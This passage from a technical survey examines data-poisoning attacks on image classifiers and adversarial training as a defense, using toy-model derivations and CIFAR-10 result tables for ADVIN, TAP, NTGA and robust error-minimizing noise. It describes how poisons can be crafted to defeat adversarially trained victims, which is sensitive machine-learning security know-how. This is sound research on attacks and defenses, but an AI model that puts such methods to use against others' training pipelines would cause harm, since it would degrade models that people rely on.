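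The theorem differs from practice in other ways too. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the adversarial loss that a victim measures may be lower than the true bound. Low loss on the clean training images also doesn't guarantee low loss on test images, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defense relies on ordinary generalization. The victim usually doesn't know the poison budget either. If the radius is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, the bound becomes loose and the network gives up useful features unnecessarily.

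### Reversed and strengthened features

Tao and colleagues analysed a mixture of two Gaussian classes to see what adversarial training does to the features. The mixture has the same form as the toy model of the previous sections, but with $d$ weak features of mean $\eta y$ (here $\eta$ is a fixed number, not a perturbation) and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The poisoner may shift each feature by $2\eta$ but does not change the robust one. The poisoner can reverse the weak features, so that their means become $-\eta y$, or strengthen them to $3\eta y$.

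Strengthening leaves the features pointing to the correct label, but a standard victim then gives them three times the weight they should have on clean data. The table gives the clean accuracy of the best linear classifier for each kind of poisoned data. The robust victim trains at radius $2\eta$, and $s = d\eta^2$ is the combined strength of the weak features.

| Poison | Standard victim | Robust victim |
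|---|---|---|
| Reversed weak features | $\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-s}{\sigma\sqrt{1+s}}\right)$ | $\Phi\!\left(\frac1\sigma\right)$ |
| Strengthened weak features | $\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+3s}{\sigma\sqrt{1+9s}}\right)$ | $\Phi\!\left(\frac{s+1-2\eta}{\sigma\sqrt{s+(1-2\eta)^2}}\right)$ |

In the toy model with η = 0.1, $d$ = 100 and σ = 1, reversal lowers the standard victim's accuracy from 92% to 50%, and adversarial training raises it to 84%. Strengthening lowers accuracy only to 90%, and adversarial training restores it to 92%. Reversal is always more harmful than strengthening, and its effect on a standard victim grows with the number of weak features.

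Tao and colleagues proved that the robust victim does better under both poisons whenever η is below 1/3. It does better under reversal because it ignores the weak features, while the standard victim gives them weights with the wrong sign. Under strengthening, the robust victim still uses the weak features but gives them less weight than the standard victim does. On clean data, the ideal weight of a weak feature is η times that of the robust one. The standard victim's ratio is $3\eta$ and the robust victim's is $\eta/(1-2\eta)$, which is closer to the ideal when η is below 1/3. These results cover only linear classifiers and two particular poisons, so they illustrate a mechanism without proving that it operates in deep networks.

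### The toy model under a misleading poison

In the toy model, a poisoner with a budget of 0.2 did slightly more damage because it also attacked the robust feature. The feature means after poisoning were 0.8 and −0.1, and a standard victim scored 44% on clean inputs.

The rule of Dobriban and colleagues for adversarial training moves every mean towards zero by the training radius, stopping at zero. At radius 0.05 the victim therefore gives the robust feature a weight of 0.75 and each weak feature a weight of −0.05. On clean inputs its weighted total has mean $0.75-100\times0.05\times0.1=0.25$ and standard deviation 0.90, which gives an accuracy of $\Phi(0.28)$, or 61%. At radius 0.1 the weak features get zero weight and accuracy rises to 84%, where it stays at radius 0.2, the radius at which the theorem starts to apply. Training on clean data at these two radii would also have given 84%,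 so the poison no longer reduces the victim's accuracy.

A radius of half the poison budget is enough here because the poisoner used the other half to cancel the features' original correlation with the label. A shortcut has no original correlation to cancel. The shortcut from the previous section shifts each of a hundred otherwise meaningless numbers by $0.2\cdot y$. This gives them means of 0.2, and the victim needs the full radius of 0.2 to remove those means.

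| Training radius | Clean data | Reversed features | Planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 92% | 44% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 61% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 84% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The shortcut does less damage to a victim with standard training but still works at a larger adversarial training radius. At radius 0.1, the poisoned victim is less accurate than under standard training (75% compared with 79%), because adversarial training has stopped it from using its weak features but not the shortcut.

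### Six attacks

Tao and colleagues used an existing poison, L2C, and made five of their own. L2C, by Ji Feng and colleagues, trains a network to generate the perturbations and comes close to solving the poisoner's two-level problem directly. This took about five days on CIFAR-10. Four of the other attacks use an ordinary pretrained classifier as the surrogate. They differ in whether the perturbation pushes an image towards a fixed wrong class or makes its correct class more obvious, and in whether the poisoner computes it separately for each image or shares one pattern across a class. These attacks took 30 to 40 minutes, including training the surrogate. The last attack adds one random pattern per class and took six seconds.

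The separate adversarial attack is nearly the same as the class-targeted poisons of Fowl and colleagues, except that it uses 100 PGD steps and no differentiable augmentation. The separate helpful attack is a simplified form of error-minimizing noise that keeps the surrogate frozen.

The victims were ResNet-18 networks trained on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 images, with a poison budget and training radius of 8/255. The table gives their percentage accuracy on clean test images. "Random noise" means that training used random perturbations of the same maximum size instead of searching for harmful ones. FAT is a variant of adversarial training that introduces difficult perturbations gradually.

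| Training data | Standard | Random noise | Adversarial (PGD) | Adversarial (FAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 87.43 |
| L2C | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | 85.51 |
| Adversarial, separate | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | 86.05 |
| Helpful, separate | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | 88.98 |
| Adversarial, shared | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | 84.39 |
| Helpful, shared | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | 84.22 |
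| Random, shared | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | 87.78 |

Under PGD adversarial training, no poison lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 2.4 points compared with the same training on clean data. Two appear to have raised it by more than a point. A gain from the helpful perturbations would fit the Gaussian model, in which a robust victim does well on strengthened features, but each figure comes from a single run and differences this small may be chance. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, so the defense depends on searching for the worst perturbation.

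Poisons made on a VGG-16 also damaged standard victims of four other architectures, and adversarial training restored much of the accuracy in every case. It did the same for networks that learned from unlabeled images by predicting how far each had been rotated.

Tao and colleagues also varied the training radius while measuring perturbations by Euclidean length instead of largest entry. The poisons had length 0.5, but victims did best at smaller radii, about 0.4 for patterns shared across a class and about 0.25 for perturbations computed separately. A radius of about 0.1 already removed most of the effect of the random patterns.

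Adversarial training must also allow the right kinds of changes to the input. Harshay Shah and colleagues built images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck, with the digit always matching the class. Networks trained on these images rely on the digit and not the photograph. Shah and colleagues tried adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy was only about 50%, the level of guessing, when the digits were scrambled at test time. Tao and colleagues allowed the adversary to change the digit completely but not to touch the photograph, and accuracy rose to between 88.6% and 91.2%, depending on the architecture. They could do this only because they knew where the shortcut was, and a victim facing an unknown poison would have to guess which changes to allow.

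Fowl and colleagues tested the defense on their own class-targeted poisons. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 averaged 83.01% accuracy over five runs, compared with 94.56% for standard training on clean data. If they used the common training radius of 8/255, most of the difference comes from adversarial training itself, since Tao and colleagues' adversarially trained victims scored only 85.18% on clean data. Huang and colleagues obtained a similar 85% on error-minimizing noise. When they raised the poison budget to 24/255 but kept the training radius at 8/255, far outside the theorem's conditions, the victim still reached 79%.

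### How large a radius the victim needs

A victim would prefer to train with a radius smaller than 8/255 if that were enough to counter the poison. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) measured how small the radius could be for three poisons made with standard surrogates, each with a budget of 8/255. The poisons are error-minimizing noise (EM), from Huang and colleagues; targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), the class-targeted method of Fowl and colleagues; and the neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA), which Chia-Hung Yuan and Shan-Hung Wu published in 2021.

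NTGA replaces the trained surrogate with a formula, as Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, explain. In the limit of infinite width, a network's training follows a fixed rule, under which its output for a new image depends on how similar that image is to each training image. The similarity, called the neural tangent kernel, is

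$$K(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta)\big],$$

the inner product of the network's gradients at the two images, averaged over random initial parameters. Roughly, two images are similar if a training step on one also changes the output for the other. The poisoner can therefore calculate what a wide network would predict after training on the perturbed images, and adjust the perturbations by gradient ascent to raise its loss on a separate set of clean images. This avoids a commitment to any one architecture, but the formula still describes a victim that trains ordinarily.

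The table gives the clean test accuracy of ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10, in percent. The poisoner perturbed every training image.

| Victim's training radius | Clean | EM | TAP | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 16.27 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 41.53 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 85.13 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 89.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 88.96 |

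Adversarial training with a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the poison budget, removes most of TAP's effect and brings the victim to 92.16% accuracy, less than two points below the result on clean data. At the same radius, error-minimizing noise still holds accuracy to 22.08%, and it still does serious damage at 2/255. By 4/255, all three poisons have lost nearly all their effect. Accuracy at 4/255 was also within three points of the clean result with other architectures, including a VGG-16 and a wide ResNet.

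All of these radii are smaller than the poison budget, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Adversarial training evidently only has to make the planted features unreliable to be useful, even if it can't reach the original image.

### Why the poisons fail at different radii

Fu and colleagues use the training loss to explain why error-minimizing noise fails against adversarial training. Under standard training, the noise works by leaving the victim almost no loss to learn from. An adversarially trained victim perturbs each image again in whatever direction raises its loss, which gives it something to learn. In their plots of the training loss, the curve for poisoned data rose with the adversarial training radius until it coincided with the curve for clean data. They concluded that the noise must keep the adversarial loss low, and designed robust error-minimizing noise to do this.

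This explanation doesn't apply to TAP, which relies on wrong-class features that are easy to add using the surrogate, rather than on low loss. If a small perturbation can add such a feature, a small perturbation from the victim's inner maximization can probably disguise it, so the victim learns to ignore it. Error-minimizing noise is optimized jointly with its surrogate, which may let it build up a pattern that takes a larger perturbation to hide. In the toy model, a misleading poison also uses part of its perturbation budget to cancel real features, while a shortcut does not, which may be another reason for the difference.

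These explanations fit the CIFAR-10 results, but Fu and colleagues' other datasets don't show the same order. The table compares victims trained at a radius of 1/255.

| Dataset | Clean | EM | TAP | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 41.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.90 | 71.47 | 70.03 | 65.74 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 76.20 | 74.88 | 75.14 | 63.28 |

On CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, error-minimizing noise already fails at 1/255, although it reduced standard victims to below 2% accuracy on both. The objective alone therefore can't explain why the noise persists on CIFAR-10. The number of classes and the way the noise was optimized for each dataset may play a part. NTGA withstood adversarial training longest on these two datasets, but it lowered the victim's accuracy by only about 6 and 13 points.

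The experiments of Tao and colleagues also count against a simple division of noise into misleading and helpful. Their adversarial and helpful perturbations both had a best training radius of about 0.25 when made separately for each example, and about 0.4 when shared across a class. Sharing a pattern made more difference here than the direction of the perturbation. The random patterns, the purest shortcut, were the easiest to defeat. The comparison is imperfect because the radius that gives the best accuracy also depends on how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, and because their helpful perturbations came from a frozen surrogate.

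Hapuarachchi and Xiong confirmed in new experiments that NTGA is vulnerable to adversarial training. They also found that several other poisons protect data better than NTGA does.

### Poisoned images become useful again

Adversarial training lets a victim learn more from the poisoned images in a mixed dataset, which normally add little to what it can learn from the clean ones. Fu and colleagues poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise and adversarially trained a victim at a radius of 2/255. It reached 91.14% accuracy, compared with 83.37% when it trained on the clean 20% alone. At a radius of 4/255, the figures were 89.10% and 79.41%. With standard training, Huang and colleagues had found that the poisoned images added only about two and a half points.

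For a person protecting their own photographs, this is worse than a victim that only withstands the poison, because the scraper gets nearly the full benefit of the perturbed images. TAP and NTGA did no better in this test, where the victim reached accuracies of 91.48% and 91.74% at the smaller radius.

### The price

When the training data is not poisoned, adversarial training lowers the victim's accuracy by about 1 point at a training radius of 1/255 and 5 points at 4/255, as the clean column of the CIFAR-10 table shows. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, victims trained at 8/255 lost more than 9 points with PGD training and about 7 with FAT.

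Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more on harder datasets. Fu and colleagues found that training at 4/255 reduced it from 76.27% to 64.50% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.66% to 66.62% on the ImageNet subset. In 2021, Fowl and colleagues cited a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. Training recipes have changed since then, so that figure reflects the methods of the time. Tao and colleagues add that adversarial training can widen accuracy gaps between groups in the data, which can't be seen in average accuracy.

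Adversarial training with the seven PGD steps that Tao and colleagues used takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training for the same number of epochs. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the parameter update requires one more of each. They report 25.9 minutes for standard training of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so adversarial training would take about three and a half hours. The random class patterns it defends against took six seconds to produce.

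A victim with even a small set of trustworthy clean images can lose less accuracy by trying several radii and keeping the one with the best clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with the best radius Fu and colleagues tested, a victim of TAP would end up only 2.5 points below standard training on clean data, and a victim of error-minimizing noise 6 points below. Each additional radius requires another full training run, though, and a victim without clean images has no reliable way to choose. Accuracy on held-out poisoned images is a poor guide, because a network that has learned the poison may do very well on them.

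## Adversarial examples from a robust surrogate

Adversarial training defeats ordinary poisons because it teaches the victim to ignore most of the features that a standard surrogate can plant. The poisoner can respond by training the surrogate adversarially too, so that the perturbations act on features a robust victim still uses. Two 2021 papers tried this and got very different results. Fowl and colleagues found that poisons from a robust surrogate hardly worked, even against standard victims. Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, allowed perturbations four times as large, and their poisons brought the robust accuracy of adversarially trained victims close to zero and also ruined standard victims.

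### Small perturbations from a robust network

Fowl and colleagues replaced their usual surrogate with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, then used standard training to train the same five kinds of victim on the resulting CIFAR-10 poisons. The table gives the victims' percentage accuracy on clean test images, with results for the untargeted poisons from a standard ResNet-18 for comparison.

| Training data | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
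|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.24 | 94.56 | 94.68 | 94.90 | 92.31 |
| Poisons from the robust surrogate | 85.58 | 81.79 | 80.99 | 80.39 | 77.70 |
| Poisons from the standard surrogate | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |

Fowl and colleagues call the robust surrogate's poisons ineffective. Their brief explanation cites the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that robust networks classify with a different and less brittle set of features. "Ineffective" is a little strong, because the poisons lowered the victims' accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, and the ResNet-18 scored about 9 points below one trained on data with random noise of the same size. Still, the poisons were too weak for a poisoner to choose them over standard ones.

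The same result holds in the toy model. A surrogate trained at radius 0.2 puts all its weight on the robust feature, so a poisoner who attacks it has no reason to change the hundred weak ones. The poisoner uses a budget of 0.2 to lower the robust feature's mean from 1 to 0.8. A standard victim trained on this data gives the feature slightly too little weight, but its clean accuracy is $\Phi(1.41)$, or 92%, which to the nearest percent is the same as without poison. A victim trained at radius 0.2 also loses no accuracy, because it uses only the robust feature, whose mean still has the correct sign.

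A second obstacle in a real network is that the surrogate resists the attack. The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still classified about half of the test images correctly under PGD at 8/255. If the surrogate that Fowl and colleagues used to craft their poisoned images was similarly robust, even that network still classified many of them correctly.

They don't state how robust the surrogate was, or whether these poisons were untargeted or class-targeted. Judging by test-time attacks, the surrogate's training radius could matter a good deal. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii, measured by Euclidean length, and examined how much each had in common with a standard network. For each robust network, they used the image-adjusting method of Ilyas and colleagues to make a set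 of test images in which only the features that network used should be useful.

A separate standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of the images adjusted using a standard network. Its accuracy rose to 79.9% when the images were adjusted using a network trained at radius 1/16, then fell to 69.2% at radius 1/2 and 56.3% at radius 1. A slightly robust network apparently shares more of its features with other networks. Springer and colleagues suspect that slight robustness removes accidental patterns peculiar to the dataset but keeps small patterns that belong to larger, recognizable ones, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Stronger robustness also removes useful features.

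Adversarial perturbations of length up to 2 also fooled standard networks of other architectures most often when the source network had a training radius of about 1/16, and less often as the radius grew beyond that. The gain over a standard source was slight for untargeted attacks. It was large for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class, because those hardly ever worked from a standard source.

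A perturbation that uses its full budget of 8/255 on all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has length 1.74, so these attacks were about as large as Fowl and colleagues' poisons. The best source had a training radius 1/32 the size of the attack. A surrogate trained at the customary 8/255 would have a much larger radius than that, and a much less robust one might have made far better poisons. But these attacks target networks that are already trained, and their results did not predict poisoning well in Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted experiments, where a standard surrogate was effective.

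### Perturbations of 32/255

Wang and colleagues designed ADVIN to harm a victim that trains adversarially, usually at 8/255. Its poison budget is 32/255, so each pixel value can change by up to about an eighth of its full range. The upper bound on the clean loss doesn't apply here, because the clean image lies well outside the region that the victim searches around each poisoned one.

At this budget, poisons from a robust surrogate lowered the victim's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. Poisons from a standard surrogate had almost no effect, even though they were four times as large as the victim's training radius.

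Poisons made with standard surrogates also barely reduce a victim's robustness at the smaller budget. In a later paper, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), Tao and colleagues trained victims at 8/255 on Fowl and colleagues' poisons. Natural accuracy fell from 82.17% to 77.35%, but robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, fell only from 46.99% to 46.13%.

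The toy model's results match those of Wang and colleagues for the robust surrogate but not for the standard one. The table below extends the toy model to a budget of 0.8, four times the robust victim's training radius of 0.2, and shows accuracy on clean inputs.

| Surrogate | Poison budget | Standard victim | Robust victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.2 | 44% | 84% |
| Robust | 0.2 | 92% | 84% |
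| Standard | 0.8 | 17% | 16% |
| Robust | 0.8 | 88% | 50% |

At the larger budget, the robust surrogate's poison lowers the robust feature's mean from 1 to 0.2. A robust victim's adversarial training removes the remaining 0.2, which leaves the victim nothing to learn from. So a large perturbation from a robust surrogate can disable a robust victim but barely affect a standard victim, which still has the weak features.

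The model and the experiment disagree in the row for the standard surrogate. In the model, a budget of 0.8 pushes every weak feature's mean to −0.7, and adversarial training at 0.2 can't undo that, so the victim learns a hundred reversed features and is wrong far more often than right. In a linear model, the attack can push a non-robust feature as far as the budget allows, and the effect grows in proportion. Deep networks evidently don't behave like that when the surrogate is an ordinary frozen classifier. Perhaps the attack achieves its objective on the surrogate in a slightly different way for each image, so that no single strong pattern builds up across a class, but neither paper measures this.

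### Choosing the wrong labels

With a robust surrogate, the victim still had a robust accuracy of about 30%. Wang and colleagues next compared five rules for choosing which wrong class each image should move towards. They built ADVIN on a consistent target mapping, in which each class has its own wrong class, as in Fowl and colleagues' three-place shift.

Some arithmetic shows why consistency should help. Suppose the poisoner plants features of a target class $t$ in an image labeled $y$, where CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. The victim will rely on the planted features only if they help it predict $y$. How much they could help is the mutual information between the two,

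$$I(y;t)=H(t)-H(t\mid y),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. If the poisoner picks one of the nine wrong classes at random for each image, then $I=\log_2 10-\log_2 9$, which is only 0.15 bits. The planted features tell the victim almost nothing, and it can ignore them. If every image moves towards one and the same class, the features are present everywhere and tell it nothing at all. A consistent mapping gives $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, which is enough to identify the label completely.

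An untargeted attack falls in between, depending on which classes the surrogate wrongly predicts. Fowl and colleagues suspected this weakness in their untargeted ImageNet poisons. Their CIFAR-10 results also suggest that consistency matters most when the perturbation is weak, since class-targeted poisons had a clear advantage at 4/255 but not at 8/255.

The calculation leaves out direction, though. A rule that moved every image further towards its own class would also carry 3.32 bits, but the victim would learn a true association from it, so the poison's target has to be wrong as well as consistent.

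### A surrogate that learns the wrong labels

The last part of ADVIN is how it trains the surrogate. Fowl and colleagues attack a network that has already learned to classify clean images correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues adversarially train theirs from scratch on the wrong labels that the mapping assigns. A victim would therefore not want a network like this surrogate, but its accuracy at recognizing objects doesn't matter because its purpose is to generate noise.

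Like the surrogate for error-minimizing noise, ADVIN's surrogate starts from scratch and has no use as a classifier. Both methods also need a stopping rule. Wang and colleagues ran separate experiments varying the threshold in ADVIN's rule, the label mapping, and the way the surrogate is trained.

The poisoner then perturbs the images within 32/255 and publishes them under their original labels. As with Fowl and colleagues' poisons, the labels don't reveal the attack, but someone might notice the perturbations, which are four times the usual size.

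### Robust accuracy falls further than natural accuracy

Wang and colleagues' victim reached a natural accuracy of 85.14% and a robust accuracy of 51.71% after adversarial training at 8/255 on clean CIFAR-10 images. Training on ADVIN's images lowered these to 56.52% and 0.57%. The victim did fit the poisoned training images, on which its robust accuracy was above 90%.

A network trained to withstand attacks can still classify more than half of clean images correctly and almost none of them under attack. A planted shortcut produces the same behavior in the toy model. The shortcut consists of 400 added numbers that are pure noise in clean data, each of which the poisoner shifts by $0.2\cdot y$. A victim trained at radius 0.05, a quarter of the poison budget, subtracts 0.05 from each mean. It gives the robust feature a weight of 0.95, each weak feature 0.05 and each planted number 0.15.

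On clean inputs the planted numbers average zero, so they only add noise. The total has a mean of 1.45, all from the real features, and a standard deviation of 3.19, so natural accuracy is $\Phi(0.46)$, or 68%. An attacker at test time can move each of the 400 planted numbers by only 0.05, but together these changes lower the total by $400\times0.15\times0.05=3$, more than twice what the real features contribute. The attacker also has a smaller effect on the real features, which brings robust accuracy to 28%. Without the poison, the same training gives 91% natural accuracy and 86% robust accuracy.

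During training, the model could safely rely on the planted numbers, because an adversary with a radius of 0.05 could not cancel a shift of 0.2. Clean data lacks the shift, but the model keeps the weights it learned for those numbers. An experimenter who measures only natural accuracy can therefore seriously underestimate a large poison. Huang and colleagues had concluded from a natural accuracy of 79% that adversarial training copes with error-minimizing noise even at 24/255.

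The damage carried over to victims with other architectures (ResNet-34, VGG-11 and MobileNet-v2). Wang and colleagues also tested ADVIN against two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART. TRADES adds a penalty when the network's prediction for an image differs from its prediction for a perturbed copy, and MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. Both search a small region around the image they receive. If the training radius is 8/255, the clean original is outside that region, a problem neither method is designed to handle.

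Standard victims fell to 13.12% accuracy on clean images, compared with 78% to 86% in Fowl and colleagues' experiment, so robust surrogates can poison standard victims. This accuracy is just above the 10% expected from guessing, whereas poisons from a standard surrogate push it below 10%. The difference suggests that ADVIN works more like a shortcut than like mislabeled features, but one accuracy figure isn't enough to establish this. Checking which classes the victim confuses would provide better evidence.

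A larger training radius restores natural accuracy. With a radius of 16/255, the victim scored 67.36% on ADVIN's images and 67.94% on clean ones. That radius is half the poison budget, so the theorem still doesn't guarantee protection, though half the budget was also enough against misleading features in the toy model. Raising the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers natural accuracy on clean data by about 17 points, which leaves it more than a quarter lower than a standard network's. The victim also may not have recovered completely, because ADVIN damages robustness more than natural accuracy. Tao et al. (2022) count 16/255 among the training radii at which ADVIN lowers performance.

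### Whether the features must be robust

Wang and colleagues argue that a poison must use robust features to harm an adversarially trained victim. Their comparison of surrogates at 32/255 supports this, but other results in the same paper do not.

Error-minimizing noise comes from a surrogate with standard training. In Wang and colleagues' main results table, this noise at 32/255 lowered the victim's robust accuracy by 38 points, to 13.34%. But where they argue for robust features, they say the enlarged noise lowered it by only about 10%. If the table is right, the standard surrogate did more damage than the robust surrogate in their opening comparison, which left robust accuracy at about 30%.

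They also tested STDIN, a version of ADVIN in which the surrogate has standard training. It lowered the victim's robust accuracy by about 46 points, to roughly 6%. The adversarially trained surrogate lowered it by only about 5 more points, so most of the damage did not depend on adversarial training of the surrogate.

Part of the trouble is that "robust feature" can refer to the clean images or to the poisoned ones. Take a linear feature $f(x)=v\cdot x$ with $\|v\|_1=1$, and leave aside the scaling in the formal definition. Suppose its average agreement with the label on clean images is ρ. A poisoner who always pushes it towards the label with the full budget ε raises the agreement to $\rho+\varepsilon$, and the victim's training adversary with radius $r$ can take back only $r$:

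$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le r}y\,f(x+\delta+\eta)\Big]=\rho+\varepsilon-r.$$

With ε at 32/255 and $r$ at 8/255, this is at least 24/255 even if the feature is uninformative in clean images and ρ is zero. Any pattern that a poisoner plants consistently at this strength is a robust feature of the poisoned data, regardless of how the surrogate was trained. The claim of necessity is therefore close to a tautology if it is about features of the poisoned data, but it conflicts with STDIN and with error-minimizing noise if it is about the surrogate or about features that robust networks find in clean images.

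A poison budget larger than the victim's training radius is not enough on its own. Fu and colleagues found that three poisons of 8/255 lost nearly all their effect at a training radius half as large. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the same fragility for training radii smaller than the poison budget, and in its tests with Euclidean distances every poison was nearly ineffective at a radius of 0.5. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the frozen standard surrogate had a budget four times the victim's radius and still failed. STDIN added a consistent target and a surrogate trained on the wrong labels, and one or both must have made the difference.

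The formula also shows that the argument depends heavily on a large budget. When $\varepsilon=r$, a meaningless pattern has no robust agreement left. In 2022, Tao and colleagues responded to Wang and colleagues that 32/255 is a relatively large budget, and took on the harder task of using perturbations no larger than the victim's training radius. They lowered robust accuracy by strengthening non-robust features that already agree with the label, which is possible because ρ is then above zero. This is a clear counterexample, at least for robust accuracy, to the claim that only robust features work.

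### Why standard victims survived one attack and not the other

Standard victims had about 80% accuracy when trained on poisons from Fowl and colleagues' robust surrogate, and 13.12% when trained on ADVIN's. The two attacks differ in at least three ways, and neither paper includes an experiment that varies only one of these differences while keeping the victim standard.

The larger perturbation budget is the most likely reason. A robust surrogate's predictions are by construction hard to change with a perturbation of 8/255 and much easier to change with one of 32/255, so the larger attack can plant features that the smaller one can't. But the budget may not be the full explanation, because in the toy model a larger perturbation to the robust feature alone still left the standard victim at 88%. If real networks resemble the toy model at all, ADVIN must also be planting something that a standard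 victim relies on more than the features left in the image. Testing this would require both attacking an ordinary robust classifier at 32/255 and training standard victims on the result, and running ADVIN at 8/255.

Label consistency may account for some of the gap. Fowl and colleagues' robust poisons may have been untargeted, in which case their planted features would have predicted the labels less reliably than ADVIN's. If the poisons were class-targeted, label consistency would not explain the gap. Repeating the attack on the same robust ResNet-18 with untargeted and class-targeted objectives would settle the question.

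The surrogate's training may also matter. A network that has learned the true classes pushes the poisoner towards features that people might recognize, and these are hard to fake within a small budget. A surrogate trained from scratch on the wrong labels might instead learn any pattern that is easy to plant and hard to remove. STDIN fits this idea, since it did most of ADVIN's damage to robust victims without a robust surrogate. This result does not show how much the surrogate's training matters for standard victims, or whether it matters at 8/255.

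ADVIN also makes the failure of Fowl and colleagues' robust surrogate weaker evidence against the shortcut account. That surrogate may have failed because its perturbations were too faint or too inconsistent for a victim to learn them instead of the image's own features.

Nobody has varied the robustness of Fowl and colleagues' surrogate while holding everything else fixed. Springer and colleagues' results suggest trying training radii well below the poison budget. The example commands for a later attack on robust victims, published with *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023), train the surrogate at radius 4/255, half the poison budget of 8/255.

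## Robust error-minimizing noise

ADVIN damaged robust victims with perturbations of 32/255, large enough that someone might notice them. Fu and colleagues showed in 2022 that a poisoner can damage such victims with perturbations of at most 8/255, if the victim's training radius is at most about half that. Their method, robust error-minimizing noise (REM), adapts the error-minimizing noise of Huang and colleagues to a victim that trains adversarially. The surrogate also trains adversarially, from scratch and together with the noise.

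### Keeping the loss low under attack

Ordinary error-minimizing noise lowers the loss only at the published image, and the inner maximization in a robust victim's training finds nearby points where the loss is high again. At those points the noise no longer predicts the label, so the victim has to learn from the image's content.

Fu and colleagues found that the training loss under REM stayed low in every setting they tried. This is suggestive, but low training loss can't fully explain why the noise prevents learning, because a standard network also ends up with almost no loss on clean images after learning a great deal from them. Presumably the loss has to be low early in training, before the network has learned what the images show. Fu and colleagues list a theoretical foundation for the method as future work.

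The new objective keeps the two minimizations of ordinary error-minimizing noise, over the surrogate's parameters and over the noise. A robust victim minimizes the highest loss within its training radius, so the poisoner puts that maximum in place of the loss at the published image:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le r_s} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),\,y_i).$$

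Robust error-minimizing noise involves two radii. The poison budget ε, which Fu and colleagues call the defensive perturbation radius, limits the noise the poisoner publishes. The surrogate's training radius $r_s$, which they call the adversarial perturbation radius, limits the simulated attack $\eta_i$ that the noise has to withstand. The poisoner chooses $r_s$ without knowing the victim's radius $r$, and the simulated attack never appears in the published image.

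A linear surrogate for two classes, labeled +1 and −1, shows how the two radii interact. If its weights are $w$, its loss depends only on the margin $m=y\,w\cdot x$ and falls as the margin grows. The noise can raise the margin by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and the simulated attack can then lower it by $r_s\|w\|_1$, which gives

$$\min_{\delta}\max_{\eta}\,L = L\big(m+(\varepsilon-r_s)\|w\|_1\big).$$

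With a budget of 8/255 and a surrogate radius $r_s$ of 4/255, the noise lowers the loss only as much as ordinary noise of 4/255 would. When the budget equals $r_s$, the noise does not lower the loss at all, so Fu and colleagues advise a budget larger than $r_s$.

The linear case explains the drawback of a robust surrogate better than its benefit. For fixed weights, the best noise is the same with or without the simulated attack, since both objectives push every pixel in the direction of its weight. Any advantage of REM must therefore come from the weights the surrogate learns. A standard surrogate can reduce its loss using any pattern that predicts the label, including one that a change of 1/255 would disrupt, whereas a robust surrogate can use only patterns that survive the attack, which the noise then reinforces.

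### The algorithm

Victims usually crop and flip their training images at random, and an adversarially trained victim attacks each image after doing so. Fu and colleagues put both operations into the objective, in that order:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le r_s} L\big(f_\theta(t(x_i+\delta_i)+\eta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

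Here $t$ is a transformation drawn from the distribution $T$. For CIFAR-10, it pads the image by four pixels on each side, crops it back to its original size at a random position and sometimes flips it. The technique, called expectation over transformation, comes from work on adversarial examples that remain effective when someone photographs or rotates them.

The settings that Fu and colleagues published with their code use a ResNet-18 surrogate with a budget of 8/255 and a surrogate radius of 4/255. For each batch of 128 images, the algorithm runs through these steps:

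1. Start from random noise within the budget.
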